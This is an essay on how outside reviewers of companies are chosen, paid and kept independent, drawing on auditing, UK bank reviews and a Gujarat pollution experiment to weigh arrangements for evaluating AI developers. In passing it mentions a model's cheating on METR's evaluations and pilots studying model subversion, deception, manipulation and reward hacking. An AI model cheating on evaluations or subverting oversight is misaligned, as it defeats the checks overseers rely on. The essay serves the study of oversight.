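Management's influence is most worrying when managers hire people they know. Vandennieuwenhuysen reports that Dhaliwal and colleagues (2015) found managers more likely to appoint auditors they had former ties to. Companies that did so were less likely to receive a going-concern warning. But they were no more likely to meet analysts' profit forecasts or to have the unusual accounting adjustments that can signal manipulation. The auditors may have been lenient only about going-concern warnings, the most damaging judgement,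 or the companies may have been healthier in ways the study did not account for. AI evaluators and developers recruit from the same small group of people, so ties like these will be common.

Former auditors on the committee itself seem to be less of a problem. UC Davis' *Audit Committees Not Compromised by Big-Four Alumni* reports that companies whose committees included a former partner of their own audit firm paid lower fees, but the quality of their audits was no different. This suggests that a developer could put a former evaluator on its safety committee without much risk, and would gain someone who knows what a good evaluation looks like.

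### Whether committees choose better auditors

Vandennieuwenhuysen concludes from the research that, despite management's influence, companies generally choose better auditors when the audit committee is in charge. Downes, Draeger and Sadler (2021), for example, found that committees that took part in choosing the partner who leads the audit picked more rigorous partners, and that better audits followed. But they relied on companies' voluntary disclosures about the process, and companies with careful committees have more reason to disclose it.

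Companies outside the rule provide a rough comparison. Esplin, Jamal and Sunder (2018) studied 11 private Canadian companies and found that top management chose the auditor every time. At the listed company that Fiolleau and colleagues followed, the audit committee at least met the bidders and could have refused to delegate the decision.

Audit committee members mostly seem to want the right things. Researchers interviewed 42 members for *The Audit Committee Oversight Process* (2009), and many tried to monitor the accounts properly and avoided joining committees that existed only for show. For *The State of Audit Quality* (2025), Doxey, Mathews and colleagues repeatedly asked members to choose between auditors with different strengths. Members cared most about the accuracy of the audit, closely followed by good communication with the auditor, and less about the auditor's experience, quality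 controls and record with regulators' inspectors.

An audit committee can't observe an auditor's accuracy when it hires one. It has to guess from what it can see, and inexperienced members may guess badly. Baugh, Hallman and Kachelmeier (2022), cited by Vandennieuwenhuysen, found that committees without Big Four experience were more likely to hire physically attractive partners. A safety committee without technical members would presumably be just as easily swayed by irrelevant qualities.

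Management may prefer an audit committee without accounting experts. Bedford, Ghannam and colleagues found in *CEO power and the strategic selection of accounting financial experts* (2023) that companies with powerful chief executives were less likely to put such experts on the committee. US listed companies must disclose whether their audit committee has a financial expert, but no similar rule covers expertise in AI safety, though developers with dominant founders would need one most.

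### What else changed in 2002

Even if auditors became more independent after 2002, audit committees may not be the reason. The same Act barred auditors from selling many consulting services to their clients, made lead partners rotate after five years and created a body to inspect audit firms. It also made chief executives and finance chiefs personally certify the accounts. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed that same year, which showed other firms how much they could lose. A simple comparison of audits before and after 2002 can't separate the effects of these changes.

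People who work under the Act also credit provisions other than committee hiring. Cohen, Hayes and colleagues interviewed 22 experienced directors for *The effectiveness of SOX regulation*. The directors thought committees now monitored companies better, and attributed this to the requirements for financial expertise and internal controls. Cohen, Krishnamoorthy and Wright interviewed auditors, who said personal certification had made financial reporting more honest.

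Limits on the other services auditors sell have a mixed record. Whitehouse (2015) reported research from Singapore which found that, under US rules targeting auditors' tax work, companies bought much less tax advice from their auditors but the quality of their financial reports did not improve. This should lower expectations for a similar ban in AI, though ordinary tax advice creates a smaller conflict of interest than Accenture's joint business selling Anthropic's Claude.

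Rotation brings in a new partner, but audit partners interviewed in one of the studies in Vandennieuwenhuysen's review said they needed two or three years with a new client to become fully effective. At the company that Fiolleau and colleagues followed, a partner's rotation triggered the search for a new auditor, so one safeguard gave management a chance to weaken another. But safeguards can also reinforce each other. *The Impact of the Auditor Selection Process and Audit Committee Appointment Power* tested the reactions of 118 investment professionals, and a committee with strong hiring power reassured them only if the company also had to change auditors or put the work out to tender.

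Liability is harder to isolate, because investors could sue auditors both before and after the Act.

The evidence for inspection is stronger. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the Act created, sends inspectors to review samples of each firm's audits. According to Kellogg Insight's *Audit Regulations Meant to Curb Accounting Scandals Are Working, Mostly*, the PCAOB publishes problems with particular audits, naming the auditor but not the client. It also looks for wider failings, such as a culture that puts profit before good work, and gives the firm a year to fix them. Most of the research shows that such inspections improve audits, according to *Insights into auditor public oversight boards*.

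In its 2024 inspections, the PCAOB found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinion in 39% of the audits it reviewed, down from 46% the year before. The figure for the Big Four was 20%. The PCAOB deliberately selects many risky audits, and weak evidence doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong. But two decades of having audit committees hire the auditors haven't made audits reliably thorough. The PCAOB's own future isn't secure either. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it and given its work to the SEC, although the final law left it in place.

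Inspection works by raising *d*, the chance that somebody exposes an omission. If inspection raised *d* from 0.1 to 0.2 in the earlier example, the evaluator would break even by reporting, even with no protection from the committee. Some of the improvement in auditing that people credit to committees may well be due to the inspectors.

### What a safety committee would have to do without

An audit committee hires from a licensed profession with common standards, and its auditor faces inspection and lawsuits. A safety committee could have the same formal powers and still find them harder to use.

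An auditor can point to the accounting rule that a company has broken, and if the finance chief complains, the audit committee can ask whether the auditor applied it correctly. A committee overseeing AI evaluators may have no such rule to consult. For example, METR had no agreed standard for counting GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, although its estimates depended heavily on how it did so. Management could say it wanted to replace a harsh evaluator because of its methods, and directors would struggle to tell whether that was the real reason. The committee could reduce this problem by agreeing on the main methods with the evaluator before testing begins, but it would have to allow changes when a model behaves unexpectedly.

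Licensing gives an audit committee some assurance that every bidder is competent, and gives each auditor a licence it could lose. Regulators can also act against individuals. According to *Auditor Independence* (2024), in August 2021 the SEC charged the audit firm Ernst & Young, three of its partners and a client's former chief accounting officer with misconduct over auditor independence. AI evaluators need no licence today. California will require some AI auditors to register from 2029, but until then a safety committee mostly has to check an evaluator's competence and honesty itself.

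Auditors of listed companies can also be sued by investors who relied on their opinion. AI evaluators face much less of this risk, and the federal bill would protect licensed evaluators from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes. If this cut *L*, the evaluator's loss if someone exposes its silence, from $10 million to $2 million in the example, silence would cost the evaluator only $200,000 on average. Reporting would then be its better choice only if *r* was below 0.05. If management wanted to drop the evaluator after half of all harsh reports, the committee would have to refuse more than 90% of the time to keep *r* that low. With the original *L*, refusing just over half the time was enough to make reporting the better choice.

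Without inspectors, the safety committee would also have no outside opinion of the evaluator's past work, so it would have to rely on references, its own impressions and what management told it. Directors might not notice how much they were depending on others. The Big Four partners in the recent interviews said that audit committees often knew little about cybersecurity and relied on their auditors to explain it. A safety committee could similarly end up learning how to judge evaluations from the evaluator it was supposed to judge. An inspector for AI could help by repeating some tests and reading the evaluator's notes, but it would need access to the developer's secrets.

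A large company can usually choose among the Big Four, though some may be ineligible because they do other work for it, but few AI evaluators can investigate a frontier developer in depth. This scarcity makes it harder for management to replace a strict evaluator, which should lower *r*, but it also makes it harder for the committee to threaten a careless one with replacement. Having more evaluators would give the committee a better choice only if it controlled the selection. If management controlled it, the evaluators would probably compete to please management, as the auditors did in the study by Fiolleau and colleagues.

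A listed company has to publish an auditor's opinion with its accounts every year. If it fires an auditor for planning a harsh opinion, it must find another auditor willing to sign a milder one. An AI developer that drops an evaluator often doesn't have to replace it, and a safety committee that receives a damning report may have no duty to tell anyone.

The lack of published opinions also makes it hard to find out whether safety committees work. Carcello and Neal could compare dismissals after going-concern warnings because the warnings and the auditor changes were public. Nobody can make the same comparison for AI evaluators as long as developers can keep harsh reports private and let contracts lapse without explanation.

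## What changes when an outsider picks the reviewer of a bank or a factory

An audit committee is still part of the company that the auditor checks. In the UK, financial regulators can order a review of a bank, decide what it will cover and choose who carries it out, while the bank pays. An AI overseer with the same power could pick the evaluator without having to pay for the evaluation.

### How a skilled-person review works

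Section 166 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* lets the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial companies behave, demand a report from a "skilled person". The skilled person is usually a consultancy, accounting firm or law firm with expertise in the matter under review. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, has the same power.

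The legal threshold is low, since a regulator can order a report on any subject on which it could require the company to hand over information. The FCA typically orders one when something about a company worries it or when it wants expert analysis. If it mainly wants to gather facts for a possible prosecution or fine, it prefers to use its own investigators, according to the FCA's *Reports by skilled persons (section 166)*.

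The FCA always sets the scope of the review, but it can appoint the reviewer in two ways, which the FCA's *Skilled person reviews* describes:

| | Company appoints | FCA appoints |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes the reviewer | The company | The FCA |
| Who must approve it | The FCA | Nobody else, though the FCA must notify the company |
| Who signs the contract | The company | The FCA |
| Who pays | The company pays the reviewer | The FCA pays the reviewer and recovers the cost from the company |
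| Reviews ordered in the year to March 2026 | 26 | 5 |
| Reviews ordered from April to June 2026 | 8 | 0 |

When the FCA appoints a reviewer itself, it uses a panel of firms it has already vetted for particular subjects, such as financial crime. It sometimes holds a tender, comparing the bidders' skills, staff, conflicts of interest and prices. A company that appoints its own reviewer can use the panel or propose someone else.

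The reviewer has duties to the FCA even if the company hired it. Under the FCA's rules, the contract must require the reviewer to cooperate with the FCA and report serious breaches to it, and must waive any duty of confidentiality that would prevent this. The company and its suppliers must give the reviewer whatever help it reasonably needs, and the FCA can go to court to make them. METR had no such right to help when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol.

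A reviewer that wants companies to nominate it again may still be tempted to write a mild report. But it also needs the FCA's approval every time, so a reputation for softness could lose it far more business than one client provides. The FCA reports that 11 firms carried out the 31 reviews it ordered in the year to March 2026, an average of about 2.8 each. If all the reviews are equally valuable and the FCA would stop approving a firm that it caught softening a report, *L* is about 2.8 times *V*. The reviewer then does better to report plainly as long as *r* is less than 2.8 times *d*, which means below 28% if *d*, the chance of exposure, is 10%.

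This leaves out the other services these firms sell to banks, which may be worth much more to a large accounting firm than its skilled-person work. The FCA can refuse to approve a reviewer with a conflict of interest, but it can't stop a bank from quietly giving its next consulting contract to another firm.

### Why the regulator seldom makes the appointment

The FCA decides case by case whether to appoint the reviewer itself or let the company do it, and between April 2025 and June 2026 it let the company do it in 34 of 39 cases. Holding a tender takes time and staff, and a company may already know which firms understand its business. An AI overseer would face the same temptation, so if a law merely allowed it to appoint evaluators, it might approve the developer's nominee most of the time. Legislators could prevent this by requiring the overseer to appoint the evaluator itself for the most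 important evaluations, such as those on which a launch depends.

Cost doesn't look like a serious obstacle. The 19 reviews completed in the year to March 2026 cost £47.6 million, an average of £2.5 million each. At an assumed $1.30 to the pound and the rate implied by AVERI's budget, £2.5 million would pay for about seven person-years of AI evaluation, while Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI takes two.

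The FCA's yearly figures don't show what each route costs. The FCA's *Information on cost of S166s in the insurance sector in 2025/26* (2026) does, but only for three reviews in one industry. The one that the FCA contracted cost £257,940, and the two that insurers contracted cost about £183,000 each. The FCA normally includes value added tax in the cost of reviews it contracts and leaves it out for reviews that firms contract. Without the tax, the FCA's review would have cost about £215,000. Three reviews are too few to show that either route is cheaper.

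No study seems to have compared the quality of reviews under the two routes. Such a comparison would be hard because the FCA may well appoint the reviewer itself in the most serious cases, so harsher reports from its appointees could simply reflect worse companies. The reports are also normally confidential, so outsiders know about their quality mostly from a few scandals in which somebody later looked into the reviews.

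### Reviewers that the banks nominated

The best-documented example began with interest-rate hedging products, which British banks sold to thousands of small businesses, mainly between 2005 and 2008. The banks usually presented them as protection against rising rates, but some customers ended up with more risk and heavy losses. In 2012 and 2013, nine banks agreed with the Financial Services Authority, the FCA's predecessor, to review their sales and compensate customers they had misled.

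The regulator could not yet appoint skilled persons directly, because that power came fully into force only in April 2013, so it required the banks to appoint reviewers under section 166, subject to its approval. Each bank decided whether it had mis-sold a product and what it owed, and the reviewer checked every decision.

By late 2016, the banks and reviewers had gone through nearly 31,000 sales, according to the FCA (2021). They excluded about 35% because the customers counted as "sophisticated". Of the more than 18,000 sales they examined fully, about 80% led to an offer of redress. Customers accepted offers worth about £2.2 billion.

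The FCA later commissioned John Swift, a barrister, to find out what had gone wrong with the scheme. In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2022), Swift told MPs that he was "absolutely confident" that the reviewers had been suitably skilled and independent, and that they had put the banks under considerable pressure to keep to the agreement. His testimony gives some support to the view that approving a company's nominee can be enough. But Swift's team could not recheck individual cases, so it could not directly measure how often a reviewer had been too lenient with a bank.

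Swift was much more critical of the job the regulator had given the reviewers. They could challenge a bank's decision but not replace it with their own, which left the banks "judges in their own cause". He recommended that in future schemes the reviewers should normally make the decisions. The FCA refused, arguing that this could delay payments and that customers now had better ways to appeal. Swift told the committee he did not believe it would cause delay.

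The same choice arises in AI. Anthropic writes its own Risk Reports and an outside reviewer comments on them, much as the banks made their decisions and the skilled persons checked them. An overseer could instead ask the evaluator for its own assessment of the risk and let the developer comment on it. The evaluator would then have to settle ambiguous questions, such as how to count a model's cheating, before reading the developer's answer.

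Swift also doubted that customers of different banks had been treated equally. He compared the reviewers' figures, which nobody had done before, and found that some banks had cancelled products and refunded customers in full more often than others. This doesn't prove that any bank was unfair, because the banks had different mixes of customers, but he could not assure the FCA that the results were consistent. The FCA accepted that future schemes need somebody to compare outcomes across companies. Swift suggested, among other things, a "super skilled person" to do this. He didn't think one reviewer should do all the work, because probably no firm had the capacity and its own managers would disagree with one another. An AI overseer would have similar trouble comparing results if METR assessed one developer and Apollo Research another, unless both also ran some of the same tests.

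Even perfect reviewers could not have helped the customers whom the regulator had excluded. About 10,000 sales fell outside the scheme, mainly because the customer's turnover, assets or staff numbers exceeded certain limits. Swift pointed out that a company's size does not show whether its owners understand derivatives. He called the restriction a "serious regulatory error", according to *Independent Report published into the FSAs*, a summary by Ashurst, the law firm that assisted him. The FCA still defends it as a reasonable way to get money quickly to the most vulnerable customers. An overseer of AI developers could make the same kind of mistake by agreeing at the outset to exclude a developer's internal use of its models.

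The hedging scheme also shows how political pressure can reach an outside overseer. At the time, the British government owned large stakes in two of the banks. Swift said the evidence would support a finding that the Treasury had pressed the regulator to reduce the banks' costs. The regulator then narrowed the scheme further, but Swift concluded that it had acted independently. He relied partly on a director's own minute of a crucial meeting and on an interview with that director, whom he believed. An AI overseer could face the same pressure, and good minutes would help show whether it had given in.

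Customers who thought a skilled person had treated them unfairly had little recourse. *Relief for Skilled Persons* (Given, 2018) reports that the Court of Appeal ruled that courts could not review KPMG's work as the skilled person at Barclays, because KPMG's role was not public enough. An AI law that relied on private evaluators would need to specify who can challenge their conclusions.

### A reviewer that the regulator appointed

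In November 2013, the businessman Lawrence Tomlinson accused Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) of mistreating small companies it had moved into its Global Restructuring Group, a unit for customers in financial trouble. Two months later, the FCA appointed the consultancy Promontory as a skilled person to investigate.

Promontory's report was harsh. Nicky Morgan, who chaired the Treasury Committee, said it showed that the unit's main aim was to make money for RBS through invented fees, high interest rates and acquiring customers' shares and property. So a reviewer can harshly criticize the company paying for the review, at least when someone else appointed the reviewer. One case can't show how often that happens, and the allegations against RBS were so serious that a mild report would have stood out.

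Promontory finished its report in September 2016, but the FCA published only summaries. In February 2018, the Treasury Committee ordered the FCA to publish the full report or hand it over. The FCA's *RBS Global Restructuring Group (GRG)* (2018) gave two legal reasons for not publishing. Disclosing confidential information without the consent of the people concerned would have been a crime, and anyone the report criticised had a right to respond first. The FCA gave the report to the committee, which published it on February 20, as Mondo Visione's *United Kingdom Parliament Treasury Committee Update* (2018) records.

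Without a leak and a determined committee, the public might never have been able to compare the report with the summaries. Similarly, an AI overseer could appoint a demanding evaluator without giving anyone else a way to tell how demanding it was.

### American banks and their consultants

US regulators have often relied on consultants that banks chose themselves. In 2007, Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ hired PwC to search its past payments for dealings with countries under US sanctions. The bank gave PwC's report to its regulators in 2008.

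During the review, PwC learned that the bank had told its staff to strip payment messages of details that would have alerted American banks to the sanctions. PwC warned in a draft of its report that it would have done the review differently if it had known this from the start. After the bank objected, PwC replaced the warning in the final version with an assurance that the instructions had not affected the completeness of the data.

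New York's Department of Financial Services found out years later, and in August 2014 PwC agreed to pay $25 million. For two years, its regulatory advisory unit also had to stay out of some consulting work at banks the department supervised. PwC pointed out that its review had identified payments that the bank then reported to the authorities. The fine was less than 0.1% of PwC's worldwide revenue of about $34 billion that year, so the suspension was probably the greater deterrent.

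A skilled person in PwC's position would have had a duty to tell the FCA about serious breaches, whatever the bank wanted in the final text. An AI overseer or a safety committee could get much of the same protection by seeing drafts before the developer can edit them.

A year after the PwC settlement, New York's Department of Financial Services reached a similar one with Promontory, the firm that the FCA had appointed to investigate RBS. The department accused Promontory of softening its sanctions reports for Standard Chartered, which had hired the firm itself. Promontory paid $15 million and accepted that some of its work had not met the department's current requirements. Different people probably worked on the two reviews, but the contrast suggests that an evaluator's record under one arrangement may be a poor guide to how it will behave under another.

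A review in which banks hire the reviewers can fail even with a regulator's approval. In April 2011, federal regulators ordered 14 mortgage companies to pay for an Independent Foreclosure Review. The companies had to hire consultants to look for borrowers harmed by the companies' errors in foreclosures during 2009 and 2010. The regulators approved the consultants and the terms of their work.

By January 2013, the consultants had charged nearly $2 billion, and no borrower had received any compensation from the review. The regulators then abandoned it at most of the companies in return for a settlement that included about $3.6 billion in cash for some 4.2 million borrowers, an average of about $860 each. Because most of the reviews were unfinished, the regulators based the payments on broad categories of borrower rather than on what the consultants had found in each file. The Government Accountability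 Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, blamed the complexity of the reviews, unclear guidance and weak monitoring of whether consultants were treating similar cases alike.

The consultants' conflicts of interest drew a lot of criticism, but bias in the banks' favour doesn't explain such large bills. The regulators were ordering work they didn't have to pay for, and consultants who charge for their time earn more when a review drags on. The same could happen in AI if the overseer writes the instructions and the developer pays. Agreeing a price and a list of questions in advance would help, though the overseer would need a way to add money if the evaluator found something unexpected.

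The foreclosure review also partly supports the FCA's worry about delay. Its consultants examined files themselves, while the British reviewers checked decisions the banks had already made. But the foreclosure review involved millions of eligible borrowers, and an AI evaluator might examine a few models a year, so delay is a weaker reason to let AI developers write the first assessment.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

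None of these cases shows what would have happened if somebody else had chosen the reviewer. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) answered that question with an experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required certain polluting plants to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured air and water pollution and sent its report to the plant and the state regulator. The rules already included safeguards much like those that people now propose for AI evaluators. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and an audit firm had to leave a plant after three years. An auditor that filed a false report could lose its certificate.

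Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They put 233 of the plants, chosen at random, into the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
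2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, about $900, from a central pool.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. They measured the same pollutants in the same places. Auditors knew about these "backchecks" but not when they would happen.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

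Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges backcheck plants under the old system, without telling the auditors beforehand. They could then compare the two groups:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Average fee per audit | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Audit readings for airborne particles just under the legal limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
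| Backcheck readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the backchecks showed that 59% exceeded it. Some auditors had probably not measured anything, since the price of an audit was often lower than the cost of collecting and analysing the samples.

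The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution at the plants where the researchers had assigned them, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest auditors. These firms still had to win clients among the other plants, where a reputation for leniency helped. For AI, this suggests that an evaluator could do honest work for an overseer without giving up all its business with developers, but that work would not guarantee that its reports for developers were honest.

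### Which part of the package did the work

Each plant got either the whole package or none of it, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment, the central pool, the backchecks or the accuracy pay contributed. The sample was too small to test each part separately. The 80% figure also comes from a comparison at the end of the second year, when all four parts were in place.

Auditors in the new system reported higher pollution from the beginning, before anyone had mentioned accuracy pay. Their readings then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began. This suggests that the pay had an effect of its own, but something else could have changed at the same time. There is also tentative evidence that backchecks improved accuracy. Auditors who had recently been backchecked at a plant under the old system reported more accurately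 at other such plants, presumably because they realised that those plants might be checked too.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depended on one another. Without backchecks, an auditor paid a higher fee could keep the extra money and go on inventing readings. If plants still chose their auditors, backchecks alone would have to outweigh the business an auditor gains by being known as lenient. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking samples.

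The experiment changed both who appointed the auditors and who paid them, so it doesn't settle which matters more. The plants in the new system didn't fund the pool, because the researchers had raised the money. An overseer that chose the evaluator and billed the developer would copy only part of what worked in Gujarat. It could come close to the full arrangement by collecting the fee first and paying the evaluator itself, as the FCA does when it appoints a skilled person and as supporters of pooled funds propose for AI. The developer then couldn't pay late or dispute the bill after reading a draft.

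Backchecks would be the most useful part to add. In the earlier example, reporting a problem cost the evaluator $2 million on average, while silence cost $1 million because the chance of exposure was 10%. Suppose an overseer had a second team repeat a random 20% of evaluations, and the repeats always revealed omissions. The chance of exposure would rise to 28% and the average cost of silence to $2.8 million, so the evaluator would do better to report even if the developer had hired it. If repeats caught only half of the omissions, the chance of exposure would be 19% and silence would cost $1.9 million, still slightly less than reporting.

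AI is easier to backcheck than a factory in one way, because a developer can keep an exact copy of a model for the second team, while a factory's emissions change from day to day. It is harder to agree on how to measure the model. The auditors and engineering colleges in Gujarat used the same equipment and standard procedures, but two honest AI evaluators could disagree as widely as METR's own estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol did. Paying evaluators for accuracy would then reward them for guessing what the second team would decide. It would suit simple tests with clear answers much better than judgements about whether a developer's safeguards are adequate.

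Random assignment would be harder to copy in AI, which has few qualified evaluators. In the first year, 42 audit firms worked in the Gujarat sample, and more wanted to join the new system than it could use, probably because it paid well. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year where reviewers need a lot of time to get to know each client, as they do with AI developers.

### What the plants did about it

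More truthful reports also led to less pollution. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants in the new system. Part of the difference came from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers limited the influence of the most extreme readings, the difference shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They very roughly estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. They warned that it might work less well over time, for example if the people doing the backchecks began to collude with the auditors.

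Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations. When it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or had its power cut off in over 70% of cases. When readings were less than 50% above the limit, it did so in under 10% of cases and usually took milder action, such as sending a letter.

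An AI overseer that chose its evaluators well, paid them from a pool and checked their work could still change very little if it couldn't delay a launch or impose a serious penalty. A developer that expected at most a letter would have little reason to act on a bad report.

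## Whether control over access and publication matters more than payment

The pollution auditors in Gujarat sent their readings to the regulator whether or not the plant approved. An AI evaluator usually needs the developer's permission to see an unreleased model, and often needs it again to publish what it learned inside the company. METR takes no money from AI companies, so its experience comes closest to testing whether those permissions alone can influence an evaluator.

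### METR's pilot with four developers

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the internal use of AI at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and describes the terms of the assessment in unusual detail. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, the company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report.

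None of the companies had the right to approve that public report. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements that had required it to submit some of its reports for approval. But in June, METR again needed OpenAI's approval for its text on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The companies in the pilot still had a good deal of control:

- A company could leave at any point before it approved the disclosure of its information, and METR would not tell the public.
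- It could remove or anonymise any non-public information about itself. METR told readers about this only if it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions.
- It saw a draft a week before publication and could suggest corrections, though METR didn't have to accept them.

The right to leave silently could make the industry look safer than it is. Suppose ten companies join a pilot, four have serious problems, and two of those four drop out. Readers would see problems at two companies out of eight, or 25%, when the true figure was 40%. Four large developers stayed in METR's pilot to the end, but outsiders can't tell whether a fifth joined and left.

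METR also admitted that its need for good working relationships had influenced it. That need was one reason METR offered the silent exit, and it made METR slower to contest redactions. METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

Leaving out weak criticism is good editing if weak flattering claims are left out too. Avoiding comparisons is harder to justify, since a regulator with limited staff would want to know which developer was the most careless. METR stands by its conclusions, and there is no sign that it hid a serious danger. Still, its account is direct evidence that an unpaid evaluator can feel the pressure that people usually attribute to fees. It can't show whether a paid evaluator would have conceded more, because no paid evaluator has published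 a comparable account.

A reader commenting on METR's post argued that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That was probably true in the spring. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give evaluators access, which gave the companies a reason to want a credible evaluator.

### The September promises and the dispute over publication

Dario Amodei's September pledge went further than earlier arrangements for outside testing. He called on every frontier developer to give a team of evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", so that they could examine training as well as finished models, and said Anthropic would do so at once. He also said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge about access on September 12, and OpenAI endorsed "editorial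 independence" for its assessors.

Neither phrase specifies who decides what counts as a trade secret. Anthropic acknowledged on September 18 that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Four days later, OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), one principle was that the company should have time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them.

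On October 13, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks. They said the companies feared that embedded staff would take secrets to a rival. One said the measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

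Another person, who knew about past dealings with the companies, told Reuters that information the companies want to protect can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risk. For example, the amount of computing power behind a model is commercially sensitive but also relevant to how fast the developer is progressing. An agreement to remove only trade secrets can therefore still remove much of the evidence about risk.

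### Anthropic's terms for METR

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, a workspace and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic said it could not veto METR's findings. It could require redactions in categories the two sides had defined in advance, but Anthropic would decide whether a passage fell into one of them.

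On November 5, METR published its assessment of AI research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people just over eleven weeks. METR interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

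METR says Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, a broader right than the one Anthropic had announced. The work began in August, so it may have started under an older agreement. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk. It disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the key evidence, published a table of what it could and could not discuss, and warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had removed.

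The missing evidence matters because the conclusion is uncertain. METR's main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. One benchmark index gave 1.9 for Anthropic's models alone and 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR said this gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. A reader who can't see the internal evidence has little basis for choosing between these explanations.

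On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low but concluded that they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had written in its public report that the effect of AI on its research was "not yet" a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, contrasts this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

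Anthropic evidently let METR disclose this, although the disclosure made the public wording look too confident. Earlier, in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its conclusion about the same kind of risk. Like OpenAI's decision to give METR access again after the GPT-5.6 Sol report, these cases suggest that an evaluator can publish a moderately embarrassing finding and keep its access. Again, neither review blocked or delayed a launch.

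The redactions also hampered parliamentary oversight. On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic about METR's report. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. The committee therefore has to trust METR's reading of the evidence, and *d*, the chance of exposure, stays low even though METR charges nothing.

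### OpenAI's four agreements

On November 16, OpenAI announced embedded assessments by four organisations. It presented them as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, in which AI companies had pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The four have quite different jobs:

- Apollo Research's pilot on subversion will look at training, testing, internal use and whether a model's reasoning would reveal such attempts.
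- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI chose the run, but METR sets its own priorities within it. The two have also agreed in principle on a second assessment.
- Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says it will judge how well those tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored.
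- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some of what it learns.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) says Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI. He also relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A possible sale at that price would give Goodfire's owners a far larger financial interest than any evaluation fee, even if they have refused once.

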